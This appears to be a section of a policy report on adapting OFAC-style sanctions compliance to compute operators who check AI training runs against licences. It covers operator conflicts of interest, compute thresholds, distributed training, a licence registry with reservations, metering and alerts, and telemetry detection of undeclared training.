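The management commitment component of OFAC's framework assumes that senior managers care more about obeying the law than about any particular sale. That is harder to assume when the company needs a licence to train its own flagship AI model. Google trains the Gemini models in its own data centers, and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, now trains the Grok models. If either company's licence ran out before its newest model was ready, the compliance officer would have to tell the chief executive to stop training.

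Ownership creates a similar problem with outside customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents most of its computing power from companies that invest in it or compete with it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that it has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, about four-fifths of it from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that Google holds roughly 14 percent of Anthropic and that estimates based on public filings put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens. Microsoft has invested too.

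Amazon's stake in Anthropic may now matter more to it than Anthropic's spending on its cloud. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on that cloud over ten years, or at least $11 billion a year on average, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Nolan values Amazon's stake at $135 billion to $160 billion. If Amazon stopped an important Anthropic run and Anthropic's value fell by 10 percent because of it, Amazon would lose $13.5 billion to $16 billion on paper, more than a year of that minimum spending. A loss that size would put far more pressure on a compliance officer than losing an ordinary customer would.

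Banks have conflicts of interest too, but none quite like this. A bank must screen its own payments as well as its customers', but a single forbidden payment is rarely important to its future. US law also generally prevents a company that owns a bank from holding more than 5 percent of a commercial firm's voting shares. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This limits their control over Anthropic, but they still profit when its value rises.

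Some operators might also be too eager to refuse. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. Both customers' models compete with Grok, so stopping one of their runs would delay a competitor's next model and free the chips for SpaceX's own use. Musk has said that SpaceX might need to take capacity back from Anthropic if computing power became very scarce, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Bloomberg. SpaceX can end the agreement early with enough notice, but under a licensing regime a doubtful alert could let an operator take the chips back without notice.

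The high rent gives SpaceX a reason to keep a run going, so it would probably not stop one lightly. Still, a customer needs a quick way to challenge a stop. Heim and colleagues suggest that a licensing scheme include a process for appeal and corrective action. A month-long appeal would be of little use for a run that costs more than a million dollars a day to host, so the licensing body would need to answer within a day or two.

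### Separate reporting and outside checkers

One remedy is to have the compliance officer report to a committee of non-executive directors. The committee, not the chief executive, would decide the officer's pay and dismissal. This would cost very little and would let the officer refuse a run without persuading the person who ordered it. It would work best when the operator has a stake in the customer.

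Outside directors would be weaker protection against the company's own ambitions. They normally answer to shareholders, who may want the new model as much as the chief executive does, and a founder who controls most of the votes can replace them. An operator could go further and let people with no financial stake in the company choose some of the directors. Anthropic does this through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally elects a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Most operators would probably refuse even this unless a regulator required it.

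The other remedy is an outside checker, who would compare the company's own runs with their licences and could order a run stopped. Egan and Heim suggested that their customer-checking scheme might cover companies that use their own chips, with the companies monitoring themselves and keeping records, but said the idea needed more research. A checker could at least examine those records. AI developers may also be getting used to outside scrutiny, since Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting evaluators who work inside the company.

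An outside checker chosen and paid by the operator has a reason to be lenient, so the licensing body should choose the checker and bill the operator. The checker would also learn trade secrets, such as how large a competitor's next model will be. That rules out using another compute operator, even though other operators have the most relevant skills.

A regulator could reasonably require separate reporting to the board wherever an operator has a significant stake in a customer, and an outside checker for the operator's own runs. Requiring a checker for every investment would use scarce specialists where a determined compliance officer with a secure job might be enough. For a tie as large as Amazon's to Anthropic, though, it would be safer to use both separate reporting and an outside checker.

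### Would operators adopt a program without the penalty discount?

OFAC can leave its framework voluntary because companies are strictly liable for violations and a good compliance program can reduce their penalties, which gives them a reason to follow it. If a licensing regime penalized only developers, an operator would have no penalty to reduce. It would pay for the program and lose the customers it turned away, probably to a competitor that didn't check licences.

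Some operators would adopt a program anyway, to protect their reputation or prepare for regulation. But companies are wary of accepting restraints that their competitors avoid. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will take the steps it has proposed for pacing AI development, apart from admitting evaluators, only if the whole industry does. Anthropic is a developer, but an operator deciding whether to refuse a $100 million rental would have a similar reason to wait for others.

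Legislators could recreate OFAC's incentive by making operators strictly liable for hosting unlicensed training runs and reducing the penalty for those with a good compliance program. But strict liability would be unfair where the operator could not see the violation, and a reduced penalty is little incentive when the full penalty is small compared with the rent the operator collects. An international body would also need governments to collect its fines.

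A better incentive might be the operator's own authorization. Only authorized operators could host training runs above the threshold, and they would have to maintain a sound program to stay authorized. The US government has already used access to chips in this way. In 2024, Commerce offered foreign data centers an approved status that let them receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The law firm Morgan Lewis' guide, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), describes the broader bargain, in which data centers carry out risk-based checks in exchange for controlled chips.

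Losing authorization could cost far more than a fine. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus 1 data center, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Closing that site to outside customers for one month would cost SpaceX slightly more than the total penalties Treasury officials announced against Bank of America in October 2026. Authorization would also give a regulator some leverage over companies that train on their own chips, because they could not lawfully train large models without it.

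The threat of closing an operator could be too drastic to carry out, because hospitals, banks and governments use the same cloud companies as AI developers. A regulator with no milder option would usually do nothing. The regime would need smaller steps, such as barring new training runs for three months, withdrawing authorization from one data center or placing an outside checker there at the operator's expense. Like OFAC, the licensing body could be more lenient with an operator that reported its own mistake or already had a good compliance program.

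Governments might also protect their national companies. Under its rule on remote access to chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. An international regime could adopt similar measures, but only if the countries that make the chips agreed to use them.

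### What small operators could afford

Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to impose a limited burden, because the proposals would apply only to operators capable of supporting large-scale AI and to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They contrast this with Commerce's 2024 proposal to verify every foreign cloud customer, which critics considered bad for privacy and American operators' competitiveness, and ineffective against hackers.

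The arithmetic mostly supports them. At the chip speed assumed earlier, an operator would need about 6,300 H100s to complete a 10^26 run within a year. An operator with 2,000 H100s would need more than three years. Most small operators therefore could not host a whole licensed run in a useful amount of time.

The cost of a full program would also fall unevenly. Suppose two specialists and their software cost $600,000 a year, and chips rent for $2 an hour all year round:

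| Operator's H100s | Yearly rent | Program's share of rent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $3.5 million | 17 percent |
| 2,000 | $35 million | 1.7 percent |
| 25,000 | $438 million | 0.14 percent |

A large operator would need more than two specialists, but even if its program cost ten times as much as the basic one, it would spend a smaller share of its rent on compliance than the operator with 2,000 chips. The operator with 200 chips could hardly afford any of this.

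A regulator could not exempt small operators altogether, because a developer might split a training run among them. Ten companies with 2,500 H100s each have as many chips in total as the 25,000-chip cluster. Splitting a run across distant sites is difficult, however. SpaceX had planned to train on Colossus 1 together with two other data centers more than 10 miles away, but network delays and a mixture of old and new chips slowed the work, according to Bloomberg. It kept the newer sites for its own models and rented out Colossus 1. Such difficulties make splitting less likely, but a developer trying to avoid a licence might accept a slower run.

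Small operators could have lighter duties that still help catch customers who split a training run across operators. Each might declare its chips once a year, ask any customer renting more than half of them whether the work belongs to a larger run, and answer questions from the licensing body. OFAC accepts that one person may hold several compliance posts, so an existing legal or security manager could handle these duties part-time. Several small operators could share a specialist, although each should remain responsible for its own customers.

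If the duties were much heavier, small operators would probably turn large AI customers away, as banks did with money-transfer firms. More of the biggest training runs would then move to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, the operators with the strongest financial reasons to approve some runs and refuse others.

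## How would risk assessment change when the risk lies in a training run?

Risk assessment would need more rewriting than management commitment or staff training. OFAC describes sanctions risks as threats or weaknesses that could lead a company to break the rules and harm its reputation and business. A company looks for them among its customers, suppliers, intermediaries, products and locations. This works for payments because who receives a payment or where it goes usually determines whether it is lawful. But whether a training run needs a licence depends on how many computing operations it takes.

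Suppose a well-known Swedish company with audited accounts asks a data center for 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for five months, and a month-old start-up that won't name its owners asks for 200 H100s for a year. OFAC's factors would rate the Swedish company low risk and the start-up high risk. But the Swedish company's order is enough for a training run of about 10^26 operations, and the start-up's is enough for less than 3 percent of that. If the licensing threshold were 10^26 operations, only the Swedish company would need a licence.

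The start-up still deserves attention, because it might be one of forty renting 200 chips each for the same hidden owner. Together, the forty could reach 10^26 operations in a year. OFAC's factors are worth keeping because they help an operator judge who might cheat in this way, but the operator would also need to assess each job to work out what requires a licence.

### What to ask about a job

For each large job, an operator would want to know how many chips the customer is reserving and for how long, how the network connects the chips, what other computing power the customer has, and whether any resellers stand between the operator and the real user. Customers normally specify the type of cluster and its networking when they order, as Egan and Heim point out, so the operator can learn much of this without seeing any code or data.

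The number of chips and the length of the reservation limit how many operations a customer can perform. Networking helps to show what the operations are for. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results at every step, so the developer wants all of them on one very fast network. A company that serves a chatbot can divide its chips into many small groups, each answering different users. An order for 20,000 chips on one such network therefore suggests training. An order for many small groups is becoming weaker evidence against training, because newer training methods need much less communication between groups.

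A developer's use of other suppliers matters because an operator sees only the computing power it supplies itself. Many large developers, including Anthropic, use several suppliers, so having more than one is weak evidence of dishonesty. But an operator that knows about the others can judge whether its own count of computing power is enough to check a licence or whether it needs figures from elsewhere.

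Resellers can hide both large and small users. A reseller with 10,000 chips may have fifty customers with 200 each, or one customer with all of them. A developer might also rent chips through several resellers that use the same operator. OFAC already advises companies to consider how their services fit into other companies' products, and Egan and Heim would have operators investigate sublessors where relevant. If a reseller won't identify its users, the operator could treat all of that reseller's chips as a single customer's.

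The answers can change after the customer signs up. Egan and Heim suggest watching for orders that outgrow the stated project, and for usage that starts to look like training when the customer said it would only run finished models. OFAC's customer rating, which guides later reviews, would not be enough, because a trusted customer that triples its order needs a new assessment of the job even if nothing about the customer has changed.

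### How quickly a cluster reaches 10^25 or 10^26 operations

A cluster's speed, measured in TPP, can be converted into operations per year. Section 744.24, the US rule on renting chips to Chinese customers, applies above 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing by 16, for the 16-bit numbers common in training, gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent use, slightly below the half assumed earlier, a cluster at the threshold would perform 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second, or about 9.5 × 10^24 per year.

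At that rate, one cluster would reach 10^25 operations in a little over a year and 10^26 in about ten and a half years, which is longer than any developer would wait for one model. But ten such clusters, each run by a different operator, could together reach 10^26 in about a year, and each operator would see only a tenth of the run.

Number format can change these results by a factor of two. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because the measure multiplies speed by bit length. A developer that trained in 8-bit numbers could therefore reach 10^26 operations in half the time on the same cluster. The licensing body would need to say how it counts operations of different bit lengths, or two operators could report different totals for identical work.

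*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the useful training speed of a leading data center at about 3 × 10^20 operations per second. That is a thousand times the speed of the cluster above, and enough to reach 10^26 operations in four days, so a short reservation can still be long enough for a large run. Egan and Heim want operators to start their checks before a customer reaches the threshold, and at a site this fast the only safe time is before the job begins.

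### Limits on speed and limits on total operations

A regulator could require a licence above a certain computing speed, as section 744.24 does, or above a certain number of operations, as this report assumes. The table applies both kinds of threshold to four rentals of H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

| Rental | Operations | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | Above 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips for five months, training one model | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
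| 10,000 chips for a year, serving a chatbot | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, but none of it is training |
| 700 chips for three years, training one model | 2.6 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 750 chips at each of ten operators for 13 months, training one model | 1.0 × 10^26 in total | Not at any one operator | Only if someone adds the ten totals |

The main advantage of a capacity threshold is that the operator knows at signing whether a customer exceeds it. Its main weakness is that it ignores how long a job runs, so it catches many harmless jobs and misses long runs on smaller clusters. Some of this breadth is deliberate in the US rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

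A threshold on total operations follows the size of the run more closely, but the operator can't confirm the total until the work is done. The operator also has to separate training from everything else on the bill, as the chatbot example shows. The threshold can also miss a developer that starts from somebody else's finished model and trains it a little more. For this reason, the treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model, a tenth of its limit for new ones.

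How much speed a 10^26 run needs depends on how long developers are willing to train. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of chip value for money, training methods and spending. A run longer than T does worse than one that starts later with better chips and methods and a bigger budget. Rahman estimates that chip value for money now grows 1.37-fold a year, while methods improve threefold and spending grows 3.5-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures give continuous rates of 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to about 2.67, so T is 1/2.67, or about 0.375 years (four and a half months).

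A developer that wanted to perform 10^26 operations within four and a half months would need about 340 million TPP, or 21,000 H100s. A regulator that cared only about runs of this size could therefore set its capacity threshold about 28 times higher than the American one and spare many more customers.

A successful treaty would make that capacity threshold too high. If governments slowed AI progress, a training run would take longer to become obsolete, and Rahman estimates that under a strict agreement a developer might reasonably train for two years. The same 10^26 operations would then need only about 63 million TPP, so the threshold would have to fall by a factor of five.

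Rahman recommends combining a limit on operations with compulsory registration of clusters above a certain speed or memory size. Registration would give operators an early warning with fairly little effort, and the operations count would determine whether the customer needed a licence.

### How well can developers spread a run over several sites?

The ten-operator example assumes that clusters in different places can train one model together. In ordinary training they would have to exchange results at every step, and a normal internet connection is far too slow for that. A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets sites exchange results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends a summary of the changes, and the system merges the summaries into a shared version.

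Google has tested this with its own data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training. The method also worked with chips of different generations, which had been part of SpaceX's trouble when it tried to link Colossus 1 to newer sites.

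Google has a lawful reason to divide its training runs, because one failed chip can stall an ordinary run. In simulations of 2.4 million chips, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that an ordinary run spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, even when it could carry on without the failed machines. A run divided among 16 semi-independent groups spent 86 percent. If more developers divide their runs for reliability, operators can't treat a divided run as a sign of evasion.

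Very large runs could spread further over dedicated cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run across 23 US sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, and estimates that the network would add less than 1 percent to construction costs. It still expects companies to prefer single campuses, since several sites mean more permits, more points of failure and harder engineering. Such a network would be difficult to hide from the operators who built it, whereas ten unrelated operators would be more likely to know nothing about each other.

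Dividing a run usually makes the model worse. Copies of the model drift apart between merges, and Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that estimate is extended to ten sites, the ten clusters in the example would perform 10^26 operations in a year but produce a model about as good as a single site could train with 6 × 10^25. They would need about 20 months to match a single-site run of 10^26. Epoch AI's own extension to 10,000 sites gives a sixfold penalty. The penalty may be smaller for large models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems these methods raise, cites work in which DiLoCo improved as models grew and sometimes beat ordinary training.

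Training runs that combine computers from different owners have so far been much smaller. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet in 40 days, using 330 machines from outside contributors and a small number run by the organizer, the company Pluralis. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a normal H100 cluster. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each word-fragment of training text, it took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a four-thousandth of 10^26.

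Another team trained a model across three supercomputers with different hardware and waiting lists. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports that this model scored 34.7 on a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, against 28.2 for the same model trained at one site, and concludes that the value of such training is currently "operational rather than competitive". But the model was small, and the experience of Google and others suggests that larger models lose less performance when training is split across sites.

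Researchers disagree about how soon training over the internet will threaten regulation. Epoch AI found that the largest such runs used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models, but that their computation was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that volunteer networks and small companies will gather enough chips this decade. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold using clusters too small for a regulator to require registration. The simulation extrapolates from small experiments to much larger runs, and Rahman acknowledges that its figures above 10^26 operations are very uncertain.

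The disagreement is partly about who is doing the training. Volunteers struggle to gather chips, but a rich developer can rent them from ten companies. That developer is the one a compute operator should worry about, so Epoch AI's main reason for reassurance is weak here. The stronger reason is delay, since a year-long run on ten small clusters would finish long after competitors had trained better models in a few months. A developer with no other way to get the model might accept the delay, especially if the licensing regime was slowing its competitors too.

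Splitting a training run to stay under a licensing threshold resembles what banks call structuring. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report. Structuring is a crime even if the money was legally obtained. A licensing regime could likewise make it an offence to divide a run to avoid the threshold. The offence would have to depend on intent, because honest developers divide runs too.

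### Why a fixed threshold goes stale

If training methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in December 2026 will take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 in December 2028. The single cluster at 12,000,000 TPP, which needs more than a decade to perform 10^26 operations, could then train an equally capable model in about 14 months. A threshold that covered the most capable models in 2026 would miss equally capable ones two years later.

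A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but there would then be more runs to check. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore only about double the count. The true increase might be larger, because forecasts based on published models miss more of the smaller ones.

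Some regulators might prefer a threshold that moves with the largest model. The same forecast found that about 15 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest, and that this number would stay roughly stable, so operators and the licensing body could plan their staffing. But if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold would be 25 times higher after two years, and better methods would make each operation nine times as productive. A developer just below the threshold could then train a model that would take 225 times the compute of today's threshold with today's methods. A moving threshold is reasonable for watching the leading companies, but not for stopping anyone from reaching a particular dangerous ability without permission.

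Egan and Heim want regular reviews of the threshold and note that it could also rise if society became better at handling the risks. Reviewers would need operators' records to review the threshold well. When Epoch AI used public information to count models above 10^25 operations in 2025, it found 33 and could not rule out another 22. Where it had to infer a model's training operations from its test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

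When the threshold changes, an operator's earlier assessment can become wrong even if the customer has changed nothing. Recording each job's expected operations as a number, instead of marking the job "above" or "below", would let the operator find the affected jobs at once when the licensing body lowered the threshold.

### Should operators put less effort into low-risk customers?

Banks could hardly work without OFAC's "risk-based" approach, which concentrates effort on the most likely violations. In the earlier example of a million payments, reviewing each one by hand for five minutes would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions that financial-crime compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, even with risk-based programs. They argue against applying their scheme to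 every AI model, because it would give the government more information than it could use and place a heavy burden on industry.

A risk-based approach also lets compliance officers use their judgement below the threshold. Evaders can work out from a fixed threshold exactly how small to make each part of a run, as they can from the $10,000 rule for cash. An officer who is free to investigate three companies with the same billing address and neighbouring blocks of chips can catch a split run that a threshold would miss. A company that rents out 2,000 chips also needs a different program from Amazon's, which is why OFAC says there is no "one-size-fits-all" risk assessment.

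The case against the principle is that few runs exceed the threshold and each one could matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, an average of nearly 70 new ones a year. These figures leave out failed runs and models that developers never announce, but even if the real number were four times higher, operators worldwide would have fewer than 300 runs a year to check.

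Skipping some of those checks would save little money and leave a substantial chance of missing a violation. Suppose an operator hosts 50 such runs and rates 40 of them as low risk, each with a 1-in-200 chance of breaking the licensing rules. If it leaves those 40 unchecked, the chance that at least one violation gets through is about 18 percent. Checking them at $50,000 each would cost $2 million. The operator would collect about $4.5 billion from the same runs, at the earlier example's rental price of $112 million for a 10^26 run.

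The ratings would also be unreliable. Operators would start with no record of violations to check them against, whereas banks have decades of suspicious-activity reports. OFAC's matrix treats a stable, well-known customer as low risk, but in AI the best-known customers are the most able to carry out a very large run. They also bring in the most revenue, which gives the operator a reason to rate them leniently. OFAC's definition of risk centers on the company's own exposure, so an operator could reasonably conclude that a missed run posed little risk to itself, even if it posed a serious risk to everybody else.

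The case for risk-based effort is strongest below the threshold, where the operator is searching for a hidden run among thousands of customers. Above it, the licensing body should set a minimum check for every run, regardless of the customer's reputation. The operator could add to that check based on its own risk rating, for instance by requiring more evidence from a customer that uses several resellers, but could not reduce it.

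Starting full checks at half the threshold of 10^26 operations would leave room for error. If they began at 10^26, a customer that declared a run of 9 × 10^25 would escape them, and a modest overrun would take it past the threshold. Developers working just below 10^26 would object to the extra paperwork, but they could afford it, since they would be renting more than $50 million of computing power.

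## How would an operator check a training run against its licence?

Under OFAC's framework, internal controls identify, interdict, escalate and report forbidden activity, and keep records of it. A compute operator could use all five steps and most of the office procedure around them, but would have to replace the test they rely on, which for a bank is usually whether a name matches a list.

Tallberg AI, an invented Swedish developer, holds a licence for up to 2 × 10^26 operations between 1 March and 31 August at two data centers, one in Norway and one in Finland, owned by different companies. It asks the Norwegian operator for 25,000 H100 chips from 1 March. Its planned run needs 10^26 operations, which would take 93 days at the chip speed assumed earlier.

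### Identifying the customer and the licence

A bank records a new customer's name, address and owners, checks them against the sanctions lists, and opens the account if it finds no match. The operator would make the same checks, because sanctions and export rules still apply to it. It would also ask Tallberg for its licence number, the number of operations it expects to perform and the names of its other suppliers. Heim and colleagues suggest collecting such declarations so the operator can compare them with what its machines record.

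The operator should ask the licensing body directly whether the licence is genuine, whether it belongs to this customer and how much of the licensed amount remains unused, much as a bank can look up the case number of an OFAC licence. Name matching does little to answer these questions, and a copy of the licence sent by the customer cannot settle them. Extreme Networks similarly relied on its own distributor's answers when it approved orders.

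An operator would need to query an online licence registry that the licensing body keeps up to date. Each entry would list the holder, the dates, the sites, the maximum number of operations and the number that operators had already reserved or used. The registry would digitally sign its responses to prevent forgery.

Card payments are a better model for this step than sanctions screening. When a hotel takes a guest's card at check-in, the bank that issued the card confirms that it is valid and sets aside part of the credit limit, so the guest cannot spend it elsewhere. The Norwegian operator could likewise ask the registry to set aside 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for the planned run and some failed starts. The Finnish operator could then reserve no more than the remaining 8 × 10^25, so together they could not exceed the licence.

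The registry should also ask Tallberg to confirm each reservation, as banks ask customers to approve online payments on their phones. Otherwise another company could use up Tallberg's allowance by quoting its licence number.

Matching the licence to the right company should be easier than matching names on a sanctions list. Apple missed SIS d.o.o. because its records said "SIS DOO". Putting the company's official registration number on both the licence and the rental contract would avoid that problem. Subsidiaries are harder to match. If Tallberg's Norwegian subsidiary signs the contract, it is a separate legal entity with its own number. The registry would have to list the affiliates that may use the licence, and the operator should refuse any affiliate not listed, even if its name begins with "Tallberg". The licence should also give each building a unique identifier, because one operator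 may have several data centers in the same town.

### Releasing the chips and counting the operations

Unlike a bank's filter, the operator's scheduling software, which assigns machines to customers, would have to withhold the chips for a large job until the registry returned a reservation. It would then store the licence's terms and block any move of Tallberg's job to a building that the licence does not name. OFAC's advice on written procedures carries over easily, because the operator still has to write down who may override the scheduler, and should exclude sales staff from that list.

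OFAC also expects a program to adjust rapidly when the rules change. Banks do this mainly by loading new lists, and Bank of America once screened against an outdated list for five weeks. An operator that queries the registry before each decision avoids this problem, but it won't learn of changes made after the query. If the licensing body suspended Tallberg's licence in April, it would have to alert every operator with a reservation, and each operator would need someone on duty who could act on the alert.

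Once the run starts, the operator has to count operations, and Heim and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The simpler one multiplies the chips' peak speed by the hours rented and by an assumed rate of use. It needs only billing records, which customers can't easily alter. The other uses measurements, such as readings from chip counters and network traffic.

The choice makes a large difference to Tallberg. At peak speed, its 25,000 chips could perform about 2.1 × 10^24 operations a day, roughly double what they actually manage. An operator that counted operations at peak speed would stop the run after 56 days, with half the reservation unused. If it assumed 34 percent of peak, a figure Heim and colleagues use in one example, the run would continue for about 165 days and actually perform nearly 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The operator should therefore count measured operations and keep the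 peak-speed billing figure as a ceiling. A measured total above that ceiling would mean that a meter was faulty.

The operator also has to decide which operations belong to the run. The simplest rule is to count everything on the reserved chips unless Tallberg declares a separate job before starting it. Some harmless tests would then count against the allowance, but nobody would have to reconstruct months of work to settle a dispute about them.

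Operators of faster clusters should report their counts to the registry more often. Tallberg uses 0.9 percent of its reservation a day, so a daily figure is precise enough. A leading data center performing 3 × 10^20 operations per second would use that much in an hour.

### The alert and the hold

Suppose a fault in the training data forces Tallberg to repeat about a month of work.

| Date | Operations so far | Event |
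|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The scheduler releases the chips |
| 9 June | 1.08 × 10^26 | Use reaches 90 percent of the reservation and sets off an alert |
| 20 June | 1.2 × 10^26 | The reservation runs out and the operator pauses the job |
| 22 June | 1.2 × 10^26 | The registry adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations and the run resumes |
| 6 July | 1.35 × 10^26 | Training ends |

Most alerts at a bank are false, and an analyst has to judge whether two similar names belong to the same person. The alert on 9 June, by contrast, comes from arithmetic, and the operator could have predicted its date weeks earlier. The operator could still use the same escalation procedure as a bank, with a named recipient, a deadline and a written reason for the decision. New York already requires this kind of documentation for the monitoring programs that banks run under section 504.3.

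Tallberg has 11 days to find more allowance. It has barely used the 8 × 10^25 operations reserved in Finland, so it asks the registry to move some of them to Norway. The registry cannot do so until the Finnish operator releases them, and the Finnish operator replies late. The job pauses for two days, leaving the chips idle at a rental cost of $2.4 million. A milder measure would be to slow the job while the parties sort out the paperwork, which Heim and colleagues compare to a bank flagging a transaction for further review.

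An operator needs two ways to stop a job, just as a bank can either reject a payment or freeze it, because pausing a run leaves a partly trained model in the customer's storage. Tallberg has a valid licence and has only reached a limit, so pausing the chips is enough. If the licence turned out to be forged, the operator should also keep the saved copies of the model from leaving the data center until the licensing body had decided what to do with them. Otherwise the customer could finish training somewhere else. Legislators would have to grant that power explicitly, since the copies belong to the customer.

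An operator usually has more time than a bank to stop a violation. A payment can go through in seconds, and a bank that discovers a violation the next morning can report it but may never recover the money. An operator that discovered a forged licence on day 60 of a 93-day run could still prevent the last third of the training. But the customer would already have a model trained with about 6.5 × 10^25 operations, which could be dangerous in itself, so late detection is a poor substitute for a check at the start. Late detection is even less useful at a site that can finish the run in four days.

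### What the operator reports and keeps

OFAC requires reports on blocked and rejected transactions to include copies of supporting documents, such as payment instructions and invoices. An operator could attach the registry's answers, its meter readings and its correspondence with the customer. OFAC's deadline of 10 business days would be too long for training runs, because Tallberg's cluster performs about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in two weeks. An operator that suspects a violation but has not yet paused the job should report it within a day.

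Operators should report refusals as well as holds. OFAC expects every American company that rejects a transaction to report it, and its *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2024) confirmed that this duty also applies to companies other than banks. A developer refused for lack of a licence may go straight to another operator, and the licensing body would be best placed to warn the rest. The same regulations let OFAC instruct a bank to notify it before processing transactions that meet certain criteria. A licensing body with a similar power could ask for advance notice of any large job connected with a particular owner.

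Sanctions rules require a full and accurate record of every covered transaction, including those that a licence permits. An operator could adopt that rule unchanged. Storage would be manageable, since nine readings per second from each of Tallberg's 25,000 chips over 111 days come to about 2 trillion numbers, which fit on a single large hard disk. But raw readings reveal a lot about how a developer works, so the operator could delete them after a year or so, once any dispute was over, and keep the daily totals and the registry's responses for the ten years that OFAC now requires.

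### Recognizing training without reading code or data

Metering works for customers that declare their training. The operator also needs a way to detect undeclared training, for example on 20,000 chips that a customer has rented to run a chatbot. It normally cannot read the customer's code or data, but it can use the physical traces of the computation.

Running a finished model takes one forward pass through the model for each piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's numerical weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text.

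In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for this difference in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, covering training AI models, running finished models and unrelated work such as video processing. Their software sorted 30-second samples into training and everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught 98.9 percent of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

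If an operator used the same software, a larger share of its flags would be false than in the study, because hidden training is much rarer among its customers. Suppose it checks 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are secretly training. At the study's error rates, it would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 30 innocent ones, so about three flags in four would be false. That is still a far smaller share than at a bank, and the operator could manage 30 conversations with customers. Constant checking would be harder to manage, because with a sample every 30 seconds, a single innocent chip would set off about 88 false flags a day. The operator would have to combine many samples before acting. Combining them removes random errors, but an honest job may resemble training all day and would still be flagged.

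Heim and colleagues had raised the same concern about earlier classifiers, one of which reached 95 percent accuracy at telling apart ten kinds of AI model. They thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also noted that researchers usually generate their own test jobs on a few kinds of machine, which makes the task easier than it would be in a working data center. The 2026 study has the same limitation, since it used no more than eight chips at a time.

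Measurements from outside the chip give similar results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. They tested only one chip, so they have not shown that the method works on other types. Researchers in both studies also tried to disguise training as other work. Some disguises lowered the detection rate, but they generally slowed training.

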